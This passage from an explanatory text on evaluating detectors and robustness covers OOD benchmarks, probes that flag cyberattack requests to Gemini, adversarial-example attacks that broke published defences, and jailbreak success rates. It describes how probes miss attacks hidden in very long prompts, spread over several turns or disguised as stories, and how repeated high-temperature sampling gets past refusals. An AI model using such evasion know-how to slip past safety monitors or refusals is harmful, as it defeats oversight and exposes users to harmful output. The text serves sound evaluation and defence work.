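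A different labelling mistake can push a score below chance. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.326 for a detector on scanned documents. The test treated memos as the anomaly, but the classifier had trained on memos and the detector's sample of normal documents contained them. The detector correctly rated memos as familiar, which lowered its score. After Balachandran removed memos from the training data and retrained the classifier, the AUROC was 0.911.

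Balachandran then based a check on this symptom. The test may contain this mistake if a simple classifier that knows the labels separates the "anomalies" almost perfectly, but detectors that have seen only normal data score below 0.65. The check caught 18 of 20 deliberate mistakes and raised one false alarm on 32 clean tests. It flagged only one of 24 standard pairs of image datasets, CIFAR-100 with CIFAR-10 as the anomaly, which Balachandran attributes to their similar categories. Standard image benchmarks seem to avoid this mistake, though many contain the contamination that Bitterwolf and colleagues found.

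### The argument that detectors answer the wrong question

Even a clean test measures performance only on the anomalies it contains. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that success on those anomalies should not be expected to carry over to others when a detector relies on an ordinary classifier trained only on normal classes.

A classifier trained to tell the normal classes apart is not rewarded for learning what separates those classes from anything else. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Its features for dogs overlapped almost entirely with its features for cats, and the Mahalanobis method got an AUROC of 0.537.

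They also argue that distance from the training data is an unreliable way to detect anomalies even when the features differ. Only some features separate a given kind of anomaly from normal inputs, and finding those features requires examples of the anomaly. On ImageNet classifiers, using the test anomalies to choose the best combinations of features raised the Mahalanobis method's AUROC by over 10 points on average. But the best choice for ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on Textures and iNaturalist.

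Low confidence is also an unreliable sign of an anomaly, because a classifier can be unsure for other reasons. An ordinary ImageNet photograph of two objects may have two correct labels, and confidence scores separated such photographs from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 0.6. A classifier can also be confident about an anomaly. With thresholds that accepted 95% of normal images, confidence-based scores accepted over 60% of anomalies on average across 14 models.

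The usual improvements don't solve the problem. Larger models trained on more data did better, but Li and colleagues estimate that even the largest had an unavoidable error of over 5% on ImageNet-OOD, so no detector using its features could reach an AUROC of 0.95. Modelling the normal data directly doesn't solve it either, because the best possible score, the likelihood ratio, also depends on how probable an input is among the anomalies. In their example, normal inputs follow N(0,1) and anomalies follow N(2,1). A correct model of the normal data assigns high anomaly scores to values far from 0 in either direction, which gives an AUROC of about 0.86. A badly wrong model, centred far below 0, assigns high anomaly scores only to high values and gets about 0.92.

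Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Li and colleagues report that all the methods they tried were near chance on the "striped" images from Textures. Images in this category often show zebras, so some of the apparent failures may be correct answers. They also estimated the unavoidable error with a linear classifier trained on both normal images and anomalies. A more flexible classifier might separate the two groups better, so the unavoidable error may be lower than they estimated.

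The best reply is that a detector can be useful even if it doesn't measure exactly what we want to detect. A smoke alarm detects smoke, not fire, but the two usually occur together. ASH's AUROC of 0.957 on far anomalies shows that what it measures is often linked to anomalies in a similar way. For the mushroom app, doubt about a mushroom's name is also a good reason to withhold the name, whether or not the species is new.

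This reply works better for far anomalies than for near ones. Balachandran compared detectors that had seen only normal data with a linear classifier that had also seen labelled anomalies. When CIFAR-10 was the normal data and photographs of house numbers were the anomalies, the difference in AUROC was 0.001. On the hardest clean test, which used online discussions with posts about Mac hardware as the anomalies, the best detector reached 0.595 and the classifier reached 0.882. Poisonous look-alikes are near anomalies, so the mushroom team has reason to worry about the argument.

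### Tuning on the test anomalies

If detectors lack information about the anomalies, showing them examples can produce a real gain. But the test can't measure that gain if the examples are too similar to the test anomalies.

Information about the test anomalies can leak in subtly, through the settings that someone must choose for many detectors. Zhang and colleagues name several earlier papers, including the one that introduced ODIN, that used test data to choose these settings. Someone who tries 50 settings on the test anomalies and keeps the best has partly fitted the detector to those particular anomalies. The first version of OpenOOD had a more direct leak. Some categories of anomaly appeared in both the training data and the test, so a detector could learn them as it would any other class.

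A method called outlier exposure trains the classifier to be unsure about a collection of example anomalies. In OpenOOD v1.5, where training and test anomalies share no categories, its gain over the confidence baseline still varied widely:

| Normal data | Gain on near anomalies | Gain on far anomalies |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | +0.080 | +0.037 |
| ImageNet-200 (200 ImageNet classes) | +0.015 | −0.011 |

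Zhang and colleagues attribute the strong near result for CIFAR-100 to the training examples, which resembled one of the two near test sets. Test anomalies can therefore be too similar to the training examples even when their categories have different names.

Li and colleagues found the same dependence in a small experiment. They trained a classifier to recognise keyboards, porcupines and a third class, "anomaly", whose examples were cups and skyscrapers. It then recognised bottles and cans as anomalies but had trouble with hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. In another experiment, they also found that outlier exposure lowered a classifier's accuracy on familiar classes in new styles by more than 10%.

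To avoid these leaks, developers can divide the anomalies by type before they start. OpenOOD v1.5 uses separate categories for training, choosing settings and the final test. The mushroom team could choose its settings with unknown species from some genera (groups of related species) and hold back other genera for the test. The test should also include something quite different, such as photographs of toys or blank photographs. The team can then see whether the gain extends beyond genera similar to those used in development.

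An average over all the held-out types can still hide failures on particular types. The detector with the best average on NINCO accepted 84% of doughnuts as normal and 98% of Galápagos fur seals, usually because the classifier took the seals for sea lions. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore recommend publishing the result for every class, and regard a gain on most classes as stronger evidence than a gain in the average. For synthetic images such as plain black ones, they suggest a pass or fail result, where a detector fails if it accepts more than 10%.

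### Probes inside language models

Language-model developers face the same choice when they test activation probes. A probe is a small classifier that uses a model's activations, the numbers the model computes while processing text, to detect something such as a harmful request or deception. Unlike the detectors above, most probes learn from labelled examples of what they should detect, so their results depend on the training examples as well as the test examples.

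In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), Kramár, Engels and colleagues trained probes to flag prompts that ask Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model released in 2025, for help with cyberattacks. They used the same threshold for a given probe on every test set. The linear probe averages its score over the whole prompt, and the attention probe learns which parts to weight more. The "rolling" probe uses the highest-scoring stretch of ten tokens (words or parts of words).

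| Test prompts | Linear probe | Attention probe | Rolling probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Attacks caught** | | | |
| Short prompts | 86% | 90% | 91% |
| Very long prompts | 1% | 12% | 97% |
| Conversations over several turns | 37% | 64% | 74% |
| Known jailbreaks | 30% | 98% | 98% |
| Attacks disguised as stories by another model | 52% | 57% | 58% |
| **Ordinary prompts flagged by mistake** | | | |
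| Short prompts | 1.1% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Very long prompts | 0.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% |

On short prompts, the three probes perform almost equally well. On very long prompts, which none of them were trained on, the linear probe detects almost no harmful requests, because a short request hardly changes an average over hundreds of thousands of tokens. The rolling probe avoids this dilution, but it still misses about a quarter of the attacks spread across several turns and more than 40% of those disguised as stories.

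Kramár and colleagues also combine the results into one weighted error rate, in which a false alarm on an ordinary prompt counts ten times as much as a missed attack. The linear probe's weighted error rate is 6.2%, although it misses 99% of the attacks in very long prompts. The weighting makes sense for a service where attacks are rare, but a reader who saw only the combined rate would not know about that failure.

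A test on attacks also needs harmless prompts of the same kind. Another probe in the study caught every attack in the very long prompts but also flagged 44% of the ordinary long ones.

When Kramár and colleagues included long prompts in training, the attention probe's miss rate on them fell from 88% to 1.3%, but training cost 22 times as much. This is a gain for a developer who expects long prompts, but weaker evidence of how the probe would handle a kind of prompt nobody had anticipated. The probe still missed 29% of attacks spread over several turns.

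Like the jailbreak detectors described earlier, probes with high AUROCs can miss many cases at a usable threshold. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) tested monitors for language-model agents that combine activations with externally visible information. The AUROC was 0.957 on the MUP dataset and 0.935 on LASR. With thresholds designed to keep the FPR below 5%, the monitors caught 64% of cases on MUP and 72% on LASR, so the dataset with the higher AUROC had the lower TPR. The study required a TPR of at least 80%, which the monitors didn't reach on either dataset even with a 10% FPR limit.

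The study then tested the LASR monitor on 762 requests unlike those in its development data. The AUROC was 0.943, and the monitor caught 71% at the 5% FPR limit, so the shortfall wasn't limited to unfamiliar requests. Part of it came from cautious thresholds, since the actual FPR on the new requests was only about 2%. But with a less cautious threshold, set for a 5% FPR on LASR, the monitor still caught only 75%.

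A change of topic can do more damage than this. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), an ordinary probe trained on one collection of maths problems, MATH, had an AUROC of only 0.630 on another, GSM8K. The paper's method, which describes activations by comparing them with a fixed set of reference examples, reached 0.753, a gain of 0.12. On a different task, where probes were trained to imitate a safety classifier, the new method averaged 0.779, slightly below the ordinary probe's 0.783.

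A probe's inputs change whenever a developer updates the model, even if the prompts stay the same. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers compressed a model by removing some of its weights, but kept the probe and its threshold fixed. The probe then flagged a smaller share of prompts. A developer who reports a probe's results by dataset should therefore also name the model version and repeat the tests when it changes.

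## Measuring accuracy under adversarial attack

An attacker builds each adversarial example for a particular model, and an image that fools one model may not affect another. A team can test every anomaly detector on the same photographs, but to measure a model's accuracy under attack, it has to attack that model. The score therefore depends partly on how well the team carries out the attack.

### Stating the threat model

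*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) includes the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities in the threat model. Without all three, nobody can say what result would disprove a claim that a defence works.

An attacker may want to cause any error or one particular error. A malware author wants a malicious program to pass as harmless and gains nothing from the reverse. Someone attacking the mushroom app might likewise care only about getting a poisonous species labelled as edible.

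An attacker's knowledge of the model ranges from "white-box", where the attacker has the whole model, including its weights, to "black-box", where the attacker can only submit inputs and see the answers. Carlini and colleagues tell researchers to assume that the attacker knows how the defence works. The defender may keep a small secret, like a cryptographic key, if it is easy to replace and attackers can't work it out by querying the model.

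For images, the attacker's capabilities are usually defined by a limit on how much they may change the image. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) argues against adding an artificial limit on computing power. If an attack works on two models but takes ten seconds on one and one second on the other, neither model is more robust.

Anyone who tries to refute the claim must also stay within the threat model. If a team says that its model withstands changes up to a certain size, an attack that needs a larger change may be worth knowing about, but it doesn't refute the team's claim.

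### The formula and its two bounds

A digital image stores each pixel as a red, a green and a blue value, usually from 0 to 255. In the most common threat model, the attacker can change each value by up to 8, so a value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128. Researchers write this limit as 8/255, about 3% of the full range. They keep it small so that a person would still give the image the same label.

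With an exact limit, robust accuracy has an exact formula:

robust accuracy = (1/n) × Σᵢ min 1[f(xᵢ + δ) = yᵢ], with the minimum taken over all δ such that ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

Here n is the number of test images, xᵢ is one of them and yᵢ is its correct label. The perturbation δ is a list of changes, one for each number in the image, and f(xᵢ + δ) is the label the model gives to the changed image. ‖δ‖∞ is the size of the largest change in the list, and ε is the limit on that size, here 8/255. The expression 1[…] equals 1 if the model's label is correct and 0 otherwise. Because of the minimum, an image counts as 0 if any δ within the limit makes the model label it wrongly.

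Nobody can compute this by trying every δ. An image from CIFAR-10, the set of small photographs used in earlier examples, has 3,072 numbers. Each has up to 17 whole-number options, so a single image has up to 17³⁰⁷², or about 10³⁷⁸⁰, permitted versions. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) notes that the exact calculation is NP-hard even for very simple neural networks, which means that no known method stays fast as the problem grows.

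Researchers therefore search for a harmful δ and count the images for which they fail to find one. Suppose the mushroom classifier correctly names nine of ten photographs. A first search finds a harmful change for four of the nine, so the measured robust accuracy is 50%. A better search finds one for two more photographs, and the score falls to 30%. Further searching cannot raise the score, because the harmful changes already found still exist, so the measured score is an upper bound on the true one.

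A lower bound requires proof. For some models, a researcher can prove that no permitted change to a given image alters the model's answer. The share of test images with such a proof is called certified accuracy. If the mushroom team had proofs for two of its ten photographs, it would know that the true robust accuracy was between 20% and 30%.

The lower bound from proofs and the upper bound from attacks are occasionally close. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) attacked a handwritten-digit classifier that its developers had trained so that its robustness could be proved. The proofs covered 93.32% of the test images and the attacks left 93.96% correctly classified, so the true accuracy under attack lies between those figures, which are 0.64 percentage points apart. The developers' own attacks had left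 96.38% correctly classified.

For most models, certified accuracy is far below the accuracy measured under attack, especially if the developers didn't train the model for certification. A proof also covers only the images tested, as Carlini and colleagues point out, so certified accuracy is still an estimate of how the model will do on new ones.

### Searching for the worst change

The usual search is projected gradient descent (PGD). It needs a loss, which is a number that rises as the model becomes less sure of the correct label. It also needs the gradient of that loss, which indicates for each value in the image whether increasing it would raise the loss, and how steeply. The search has five steps:

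1. Start from a random point within the limit around the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at that point.
3. Move every value a small step in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Pull back any value that has gone past the limit. This is the "projection".
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, often hundreds of times, and check whether the model now gives a wrong label.

As a formula, each round replaces the current image x with

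Proj(x + α × sign(∇L(x, y))),

where L is the loss, ∇L is its gradient, y is the correct label, α is the step size and Proj is the projection. A pixel value of 120 with a step size of 2 might go to 122, 124, 126 and 128 and then stay at 128.

A gradient-based attack repeatedly changes an input in the direction that increases the model's loss. This works well when the loss changes smoothly with the input. Where the loss is flat, the gradient is zero and gives the attack no direction to follow. Where the loss changes erratically, the gradient reveals little about which inputs have the highest loss. In both cases the attack stops early, and the measured accuracy may overstate the model's robustness.

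The gradient that an attack follows can vanish simply because of the scale of the model's internal scores. If a model is extremely confident, the gradient of the usual loss is so close to zero that the computer rounds it to zero. Croce and Hein found a CIFAR-10 model of this kind. A search with the usual loss only reduced its accuracy from 81.30% to 79.67%, but a set of more varied searches reduced it to 40.22%. Dividing the model's scores by a constant, which doesn't change its decisions, made an ordinary search much more effective.

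### A 13-point gain that was probably a loss

A weak search does the most damage when it works on the baseline but fails on the new method. For example, Croce and Hein ran the same four attacks on two CIFAR-10 models at the 8/255 limit. The baseline is a 2018 model by Madry and colleagues that uses adversarial training, with images altered by PGD. The new method is "feature scattering", a variant of adversarial training that Zhang and Wang published in 2019.

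| | Baseline | Feature scattering | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without attack | 87.14% | 89.98% | +2.84 |
| **Robust accuracy** | | | |
| As first reported | 47.04% | 60.6% | +13.56 |
| Gradient search, usual loss | 44.75% | 64.42% | +19.67 |
| Gradient search, improved loss | 44.28% | 37.29% | −6.99 |
| Search for the smallest harmful change | 44.75% | 38.48% | −6.27 |
| Search without gradients | 53.10% | 59.12% | +6.02 |
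| Worst result for each image | 44.04% | 36.64% | −7.40 |

In the published figures, feature scattering beats the baseline by more than 13 points. It is 7 points worse than the baseline when an image counts as a failure if any of the four attacks succeeds. The accuracies measured with the three gradient-based attacks are within half a point of each other for the baseline, but differ by up to 27 points for feature scattering. A team that ran only the first of these three attacks would have reported a gain of almost 20 points, even if its code had no bugs.

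The error follows a simple rule. If the "slack" is the amount by which a measured score exceeds the true one, then

measured gain = true gain + (slack for the new method − slack for the baseline).

If the measured accuracies were too high by the same amount for both methods, the errors would cancel out in the comparison. If we take the worst-case figures as the true accuracies, the measured accuracy was too high by 23.96 points for feature scattering and 3.00 points for the baseline. This 20.96-point difference makes feature scattering appear 13.56 points more accurate than the baseline, instead of 7.40 points less accurate.

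The worst-case figures are also upper bounds, so they don't strictly prove that feature scattering is worse. The order would reverse only if the baseline's true score were more than 7 points below the lowest score any attack has reached. That seems unlikely, because many researchers have attacked this model, and Croce and colleagues report that the two best attacks on it differ by only 0.03 points. The two networks also differ somewhat in size, so the comparison doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of the training method.

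### Obfuscated gradients

Athalye and colleagues found this kind of failure in seven of the nine papers at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, that argued for robustness against white-box attackers without offering proofs. The seven defences relied on what the team called obfuscated gradients, meaning that the model's design left PGD without a useful gradient, although harmful changes still existed within the limit. New attacks broke six of the seven completely and one partially.

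They found three causes and a way around each. The examples below use different datasets, so their scores can't be compared across rows.

| Problem for the search | Example of a defence | How the attack got around it | Accuracy in the original paper | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The gradient doesn't exist or is wrong | Replace each pixel value with a string of zeros and ones | Run the model normally but compute the gradient from a smooth approximation | 50% | 0% |
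| The gradient changes at random | Resize and pad each image randomly | Average the gradient over many random draws | 32.8% | 0% |
| The gradient vanishes or explodes over a very long calculation | Use a second model to "clean" the image first | Compute the gradient as if the cleaning step weren't there | 46% | 9% |

Thermometer encoding, the first defence in the table, also came in a version with adversarial training. That version's reported accuracy under attack was 80%, but the new attack reduced it to 30%. Adversarial training alone gets nearly 50% under the same limit, so adding the encoding made the model less accurate under attack. This is probably because the model was trained only on images from a weak attack and never learned to handle those from a strong one.

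In the original paper's tests, images designed to fool a different model reduced the defended model's accuracy to 67%, while a direct attack with full access to the defended model reduced it only to 80%. This was a warning sign, because an attacker with more information should do at least as well as one with less. The direct attack must have missed image changes that would have fooled the model.

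The two defences without obfuscated gradients both used forms of adversarial training, and Athalye and colleagues couldn't reduce the defences' reported scores. One of the two is the 2018 model used as the baseline above.

### Adaptive attacks

Each of the new attacks was adaptive, meaning that someone had designed it using knowledge of the finished defence. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share of new defences tested with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020.

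Tramèr and colleagues chose 13 recent defences from leading conferences and broke every one, even though almost all had already faced adaptive attacks by their own authors. They chose the defences to cover a variety of ideas, so the result doesn't estimate the share of published defences that fail. But they didn't drop any that proved hard to break, and every defence author who replied agreed that the attacks worked.

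One of the 13 defenses, k-winners-take-all, keeps only the largest signals in each layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image alters which signals are kept, so the loss jumps and the gradient at any one point is useless to an attacker. The original evaluation combined the defense with adversarial training and measured 50.0% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 20,000 random points near the image, which smoothed out the jumps, and accuracy fell to 0.16%.

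Another defence was a detector, similar in purpose to the anomaly detectors in earlier sections. It adds random noise to an image and raises an alarm if the model's scores change more than they would for a normal photograph. The original paper reported that it caught 71.4% of attacks. Tramèr and colleagues altered each image until the model's scores matched those of a normal photograph from another class. The detector then caught 17% of attacks at most. After one further refinement to the attack, it caught none, while still flagging some normal images.

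A third defence varies its answers at random, so it mislabels the same unaltered image 5–10% of the time. At a 5% error rate, an attacker who submits an image 20 times has about a 64% chance of getting at least one error. Anyone reporting robust accuracy for such a model has to say how many attempts the attacker gets. Athalye and colleagues favoured the defender when they tested some randomised defences, counting an attack only if it worked ten times out of ten.

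Most of the attacks in the study were simpler than those the defences' developers had tried. Tramèr and colleagues blame the original testing, in which many developers reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence without considering how to adapt it to their own. Tramèr and colleagues think this adaptation can't be automated, because no single strategy would have broken all 13 defences.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

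Adaptive attacks take skill and time, and two teams that design their own can't easily compare results. Croce and Hein proposed a standard attack, AutoAttack, that anyone can run without adjusting settings. It combines the four searches from the feature scattering table. Two are versions of PGD that automatically reduce the step size when progress stalls, and one of these uses a loss that doesn't depend on the scale of the model's scores. Another search uses no gradients, and instead makes random changes and keeps those that help the attack.

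Using several different searches matters because any one can fail badly. On one CIFAR-10 model, the gradient search with the usual loss left accuracy at 89.48%, while the one with the improved loss reduced it to zero. Different searches can also succeed on different images. On another model, the two best searches left 33.61% and 31.19% of images correctly classified, but only 29.35% were classified correctly under all four searches.

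Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 models without random components. For 48 of them, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported. The difference was more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight of those. For the remaining model, AutoAttack's result was 0.03 points higher than the published figure, which came from an attack that used far more computation.

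RobustBench is a public leaderboard based on AutoAttack. It fixes the dataset and the perturbation limit, for example CIFAR-10 at 8/255 or ImageNet at 4/255, and its organisers run the attack themselves instead of relying on the developers' figures. They exclude models that give random answers, have zero gradients or run a search before answering, because standard attacks are unreliable on all three. If anyone finds a stronger attack on a listed model, the leaderboard shows the lower score.

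This doesn't fully answer Tramèr and colleagues. For a different network with k-winners-take-all, the original paper reported 52.4% accuracy under attack, but AutoAttack found 18.50%. When Croce and colleagues ran the gradient-free search from 30 starting points instead of one, accuracy fell to 7.40%. In response, they added a warning to AutoAttack that appears whenever the gradient-free search lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient searches have finished.

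Croce and Hein describe AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, not as the strongest possible attack. Against models trained with ordinary adversarial training, it seems close to the best attack available. In 2021, the best known attacks on the top three CIFAR-10 models lowered accuracy by at most 0.06 percentage points more than AutoAttack did. For a defence built on a new idea, a good AutoAttack score is weak evidence of robustness until someone has also tried an attack designed for that defence.

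Progress on this test has been slow but real. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

| Model | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.00% |
| Adversarial training, 2018 | 44.04% |
| Best on the leaderboard, late 2020 | 65.87% |
| Best on the leaderboard, 2021 | 66.56% |
| Best listed by CodeSOTA, a 2023 model | 71.1% |

The last figure comes from CodeSOTA's *Adversarial Robustness*, a page on an independent site that tracks benchmark results. The page lists only three models, so higher scores may well exist. A model with this score still gets nearly three in ten images wrong when an attacker can make changes that people hardly notice.

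Some of the progress comes from more data rather than better defences. In late 2020, a network trained on extra images scored 65.87%, while one with the same architecture trained without them scored 57.14%. RobustBench marks entries that use extra data. A fair baseline for a new training method should use the same data and network size as the method.

Even the best robust models lose some accuracy on unaltered images. The leading robust model in 2021 classified 92.23% of them correctly, against 94.78% for a model with ordinary training. For a defence that refuses to classify suspicious inputs, Carlini and colleagues suggest a ROC curve showing how many unaltered images the defence rejects at each threshold.

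### Checking that the search was strong enough

Nobody can prove that a search found every harmful change, but several simple tests can reveal that it didn't. Athalye and colleagues and Carlini and colleagues recommend these, among others:

| Test | What should happen | A case where it didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Use more steps or more starting points | The score stops falling | With 30 starting points instead of one, a k-winners-take-all model fell from 18.50% to 7.40% |
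| Remove the limit on changes | Accuracy falls to zero | A digit classifier still got some images right when attackers could change every pixel by half the brightness range |
| Attack without gradients | It does no better than the gradient search | The best gradient search left the same k-winners-take-all model at 32.34%, and the gradient-free one left it at 20.44% |
| Use images built to fool another model | They do no better than a direct attack | Thermometer encoding scored 67% on such images and 80% under direct attack |
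| Try random changes | They find nothing that the gradient search missed | A few thousand random tries brought the same digit classifier below 50% |

The second test works because an attacker with no limit can replace a photograph of a cat with a photograph of a dog. Changing each pixel by up to half the brightness range is enough to turn every image into the same uniform grey. The model can give that grey image only one label, so with ten equally common classes it can be right at most a tenth of the time. If a search leaves accuracy well above that, it has missed changes that would fool the model.

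For the first test, Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling the number of steps and confirming that the attack doesn't succeed more often. They also suggest running the same attack code on an undefended model, where it should succeed easily. A plot of accuracy against the limit is also useful, since accuracy should fall steadily as the limit grows.

A model can pass all of these tests and still be easy to break. Carlini and colleagues say that their checklist is neither necessary nor sufficient, and they warn against following it mechanically. The tests are most useful for rejecting a score. If a paper omits them, or if a gradient-free attack did better than PGD, readers have good reason to doubt the reported gain.

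### Whether small pixel changes matter

A common objection to this approach is that real attackers don't work under such a limit. Someone trying to get malware past a filter can rewrite the program in any way that keeps it working, and someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign. Carlini and colleagues accept that the pixel limit matches real threats poorly, and they doubt that many people would have a financial motive to fool self-driving cars. Croce and colleagues warn that a good score on RobustBench doesn't guarantee that a model is safe to deploy.

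Defenders of the test consider it a minimum standard. They argue that a model that fails under tiny, precisely defined changes will almost certainly fail under looser, more realistic ones, so it makes sense to solve the easier problem first. This is convincing when the real attacker can do everything the test allows, as when people upload image files to a content filter and control every pixel. It is less convincing when the attacker alters a street sign, because they can't set individual pixels in the car's camera image, and a model might resist stickers on the sign without resisting pixel changes.

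The test is also useful when there is no attacker. Suppose a system fails once in a billion cases. A million random trials would have only about a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure, while a deliberate search might find it quickly. Probably nobody wants to attack the mushroom app, but such a search could still show its makers how small a change is enough to make the app call a death cap edible.

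Evidence is mixed on whether gains in robust accuracy bring other benefits. Croce and colleagues found that CIFAR-10 models with higher robust accuracy also tended to be more accurate on blurred or noisy images and on photographs from other sources. But robust training under the 8/255 limit generally made models worse at detecting anomalies, as measured by AUROC, so a team that adopts adversarial training for its robust accuracy should measure its anomaly detector again afterwards. Robust training also left most models underconfident. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 21% for the robust models, compared with 4% for a model with ordinary training. Athalye and colleagues add that training against changes bounded under one distance measure gives only limited protection against changes bounded under another.

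In the more recent *Position*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) are more pessimistic about the field, but their assessment supports this kind of test. They describe robustness to small pixel changes as still largely unsolved after a decade of work, and they say that many evaluations still lack rigour. They mainly argue that research has moved on to language models, where every part of the measurement is harder. An attack on an image classifier succeeds if it produces a wrong label, the allowed pixel change has a numerical limit, and gradient searches find worse cases than people do. For language models, there is no formal definition of a harmful answer and no natural limit on what an attacker may type, and skilled people still find attacks that automated searches miss.

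Rando and colleagues also present the opposite view, that the new problems only seem harder because researchers have turned from toy problems to real ones. They agree that showing a real weakness is valuable even when nobody can measure it precisely. But they doubt that the field can solve the vaguer problem if it can't make progress on the precise one, and they want each paper to state whether it is studying a real threat or a well-defined scientific question. A defence that gains five points at 8/255 is progress on the scientific question, provided that the attack was strong enough, but claiming progress against a real threat would require separate evidence.

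## Attack success rate in language models

Robust accuracy has no direct counterpart for a language model, because no single reply is the correct one and nothing limits what an attacker may type. If someone tries to get a chatbot to explain how to make a weapon, the chatbot can reply in many ways, so a person or a program has to decide which replies count as harmful.

Rando and colleagues explain why the limit used for images doesn't carry over to language models. An image classifier's correct answer depends on the image, so the limit has to keep the original object recognisable. But a chatbot should refuse to give out weapon designs whatever the user types, so the attacker has no original prompt to stay close to. Some prompts still shouldn't count as attacks, such as one that includes a harmful text and asks the model to repeat it, but researchers have no agreed rule for excluding them.

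Without a limit, nobody can define the worst permitted input. Researchers instead choose some harmful goals, run particular attacks and count the successes. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, define the attack success rate (ASR) for a harmful goal y as

ASR = (1/N) × Σᵢ c(f(xᵢ), y).

Here x₁ to x_N are the prompts that the attack produces for this goal, and f(xᵢ) is the model's response to prompt xᵢ. The judge, c, gives 1 if the response fulfils the goal and 0 if it doesn't. The ASR for the whole test is the average over all the goals.

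An evaluator has to make five choices before this formula gives a number:

| Part | What the evaluator decides |
|---|---|
| Goals | Which harmful requests to test |
| Attack | How to rewrite or add to each request, if at all |
| Attempts | How many tries each request gets, and whether one success is enough |
| System settings | The developer's standing instructions to the model, how random its answers are and how long they may be |
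| Judge | Who or what decides whether a response counts as a success |

Mazeika and colleagues found that a seemingly trivial choice, the maximum length of the response, could by itself change ASR by up to 30% under the simple judges used in earlier papers.

An ASR is too low if the attack is weak, just as a weak attack can make an image classifier look too robust. Unlike with image classifiers, the ASR may also be too high if the judge mistakes safe answers for harmful ones.

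### When two rates can be compared

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that many published comparisons of ASRs don't support the conclusions drawn from them. They treat an ASR as an estimate, like the result of an opinion poll. The quantity it estimates, called the estimand, is the probability that an attack really succeeds on a goal drawn at random from the goals of interest. To define the estimand exactly, a researcher has to specify what counts as success, which goals are of interest and under what conditions the attacker works.

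They give two conditions that together make a comparison of ASRs meaningful. The first, conceptual coherence, is that it makes sense to compare the quantities the two ASRs are meant to estimate (their estimands). The second, measurement validity, is that each ASR accurately measures its estimand.

Their analogy for the first condition is a medical trial. Suppose doctors compared the share of patients alive after two years on a new drug with the share alive after three years on the old one. The new drug might look better only because its patients had less time to die. Enrolling more patients would make both figures more precise, but the comparison would still be meaningless.

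Some researchers compare attack success rates (ASRs) that aren't comparable, partly because the terms are loose. For example, papers use "Top-1 ASR" in at least two senses. Suppose a researcher tries two attacks on 100 requests, and each attack works on a different half. The ASR is 100% if a request counts as broken when either attack works, but 50% if the researcher reports the ASR of the better single attack.

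### One attempt against 392

The clearest case that Chouldechova and colleagues discuss is a 2023 paper by Huang and colleagues, which compared two attacks on Llama 2 13B Chat, a language model from Meta. The paper's own attack, which only varied the settings for generating answers, had an ASR of 0.89, compared with 0.31 for the established attack, which added computed text to each request. Huang and colleagues concluded that their attack was more effective.

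The two figures measure different things. For the new attack, the team generated 392 responses per request, eight under each of 49 settings. A scoring program picked the most promising response, and the judge assessed only that one. The figure of 0.89 is therefore close to the share of requests for which at least one of 392 responses was harmful. For the established attack, the team generated one response per request.

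If each attempt at a request has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 392 attempts is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98%. So an attack that fails on almost every attempt can have a nearly perfect ASR. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest also giving the established attack 392 attempts, using the different versions of the added text that it produces as it runs. Comparing the attacks at equal compute would also be reasonable, since an attacker may care more about compute than about the number of attempts. The published figures don't show how the attacks compare on either basis.

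To isolate the effect of the settings, Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same 100 requests, generating 49 responses under every setting. The ASR for a single attempt stayed near 0.2 under all settings except the highest temperatures (temperature controls how random a model's answers are). The ASR over 49 attempts rose steadily with temperature. More randomness lowered the chance of success for many requests, but it gave a small chance to requests that previously had almost none, and 49 attempts are often enough for at least one to succeed.

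This makes repeating an unaltered request a strong baseline. Chu and colleagues compared 17 attacks on eight models, with about 50 attempts per request. They also sent each of their 160 requests once, unaltered, which gave an ASR of 0.31 on Llama 2 7B Chat. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same unaltered requests 50 times each at a high temperature, the ASR was 0.83. The best of the 17 attacks had scored 0.88 on this model, and most of the others below 0.6.

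The 0.83 and the 0.88 come from different judges, so the gap between them isn't reliable. But much of these attacks' apparent power seems to come from the number of attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore want anyone who reports a new attack's success over many attempts to show that the attack does better than repetition.

### How attempts change the size of a gain

The number of attempts matters just as much when a team tests a defence. If every attempt has the same chance p of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

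ASR after k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Suppose that a defence halves p from 2% to 1%.

| Attempts per request | ASR without the defence | ASR with the defence | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 1.0% | 1.0 |
| 10 | 18.3% | 9.6% | 8.7 |
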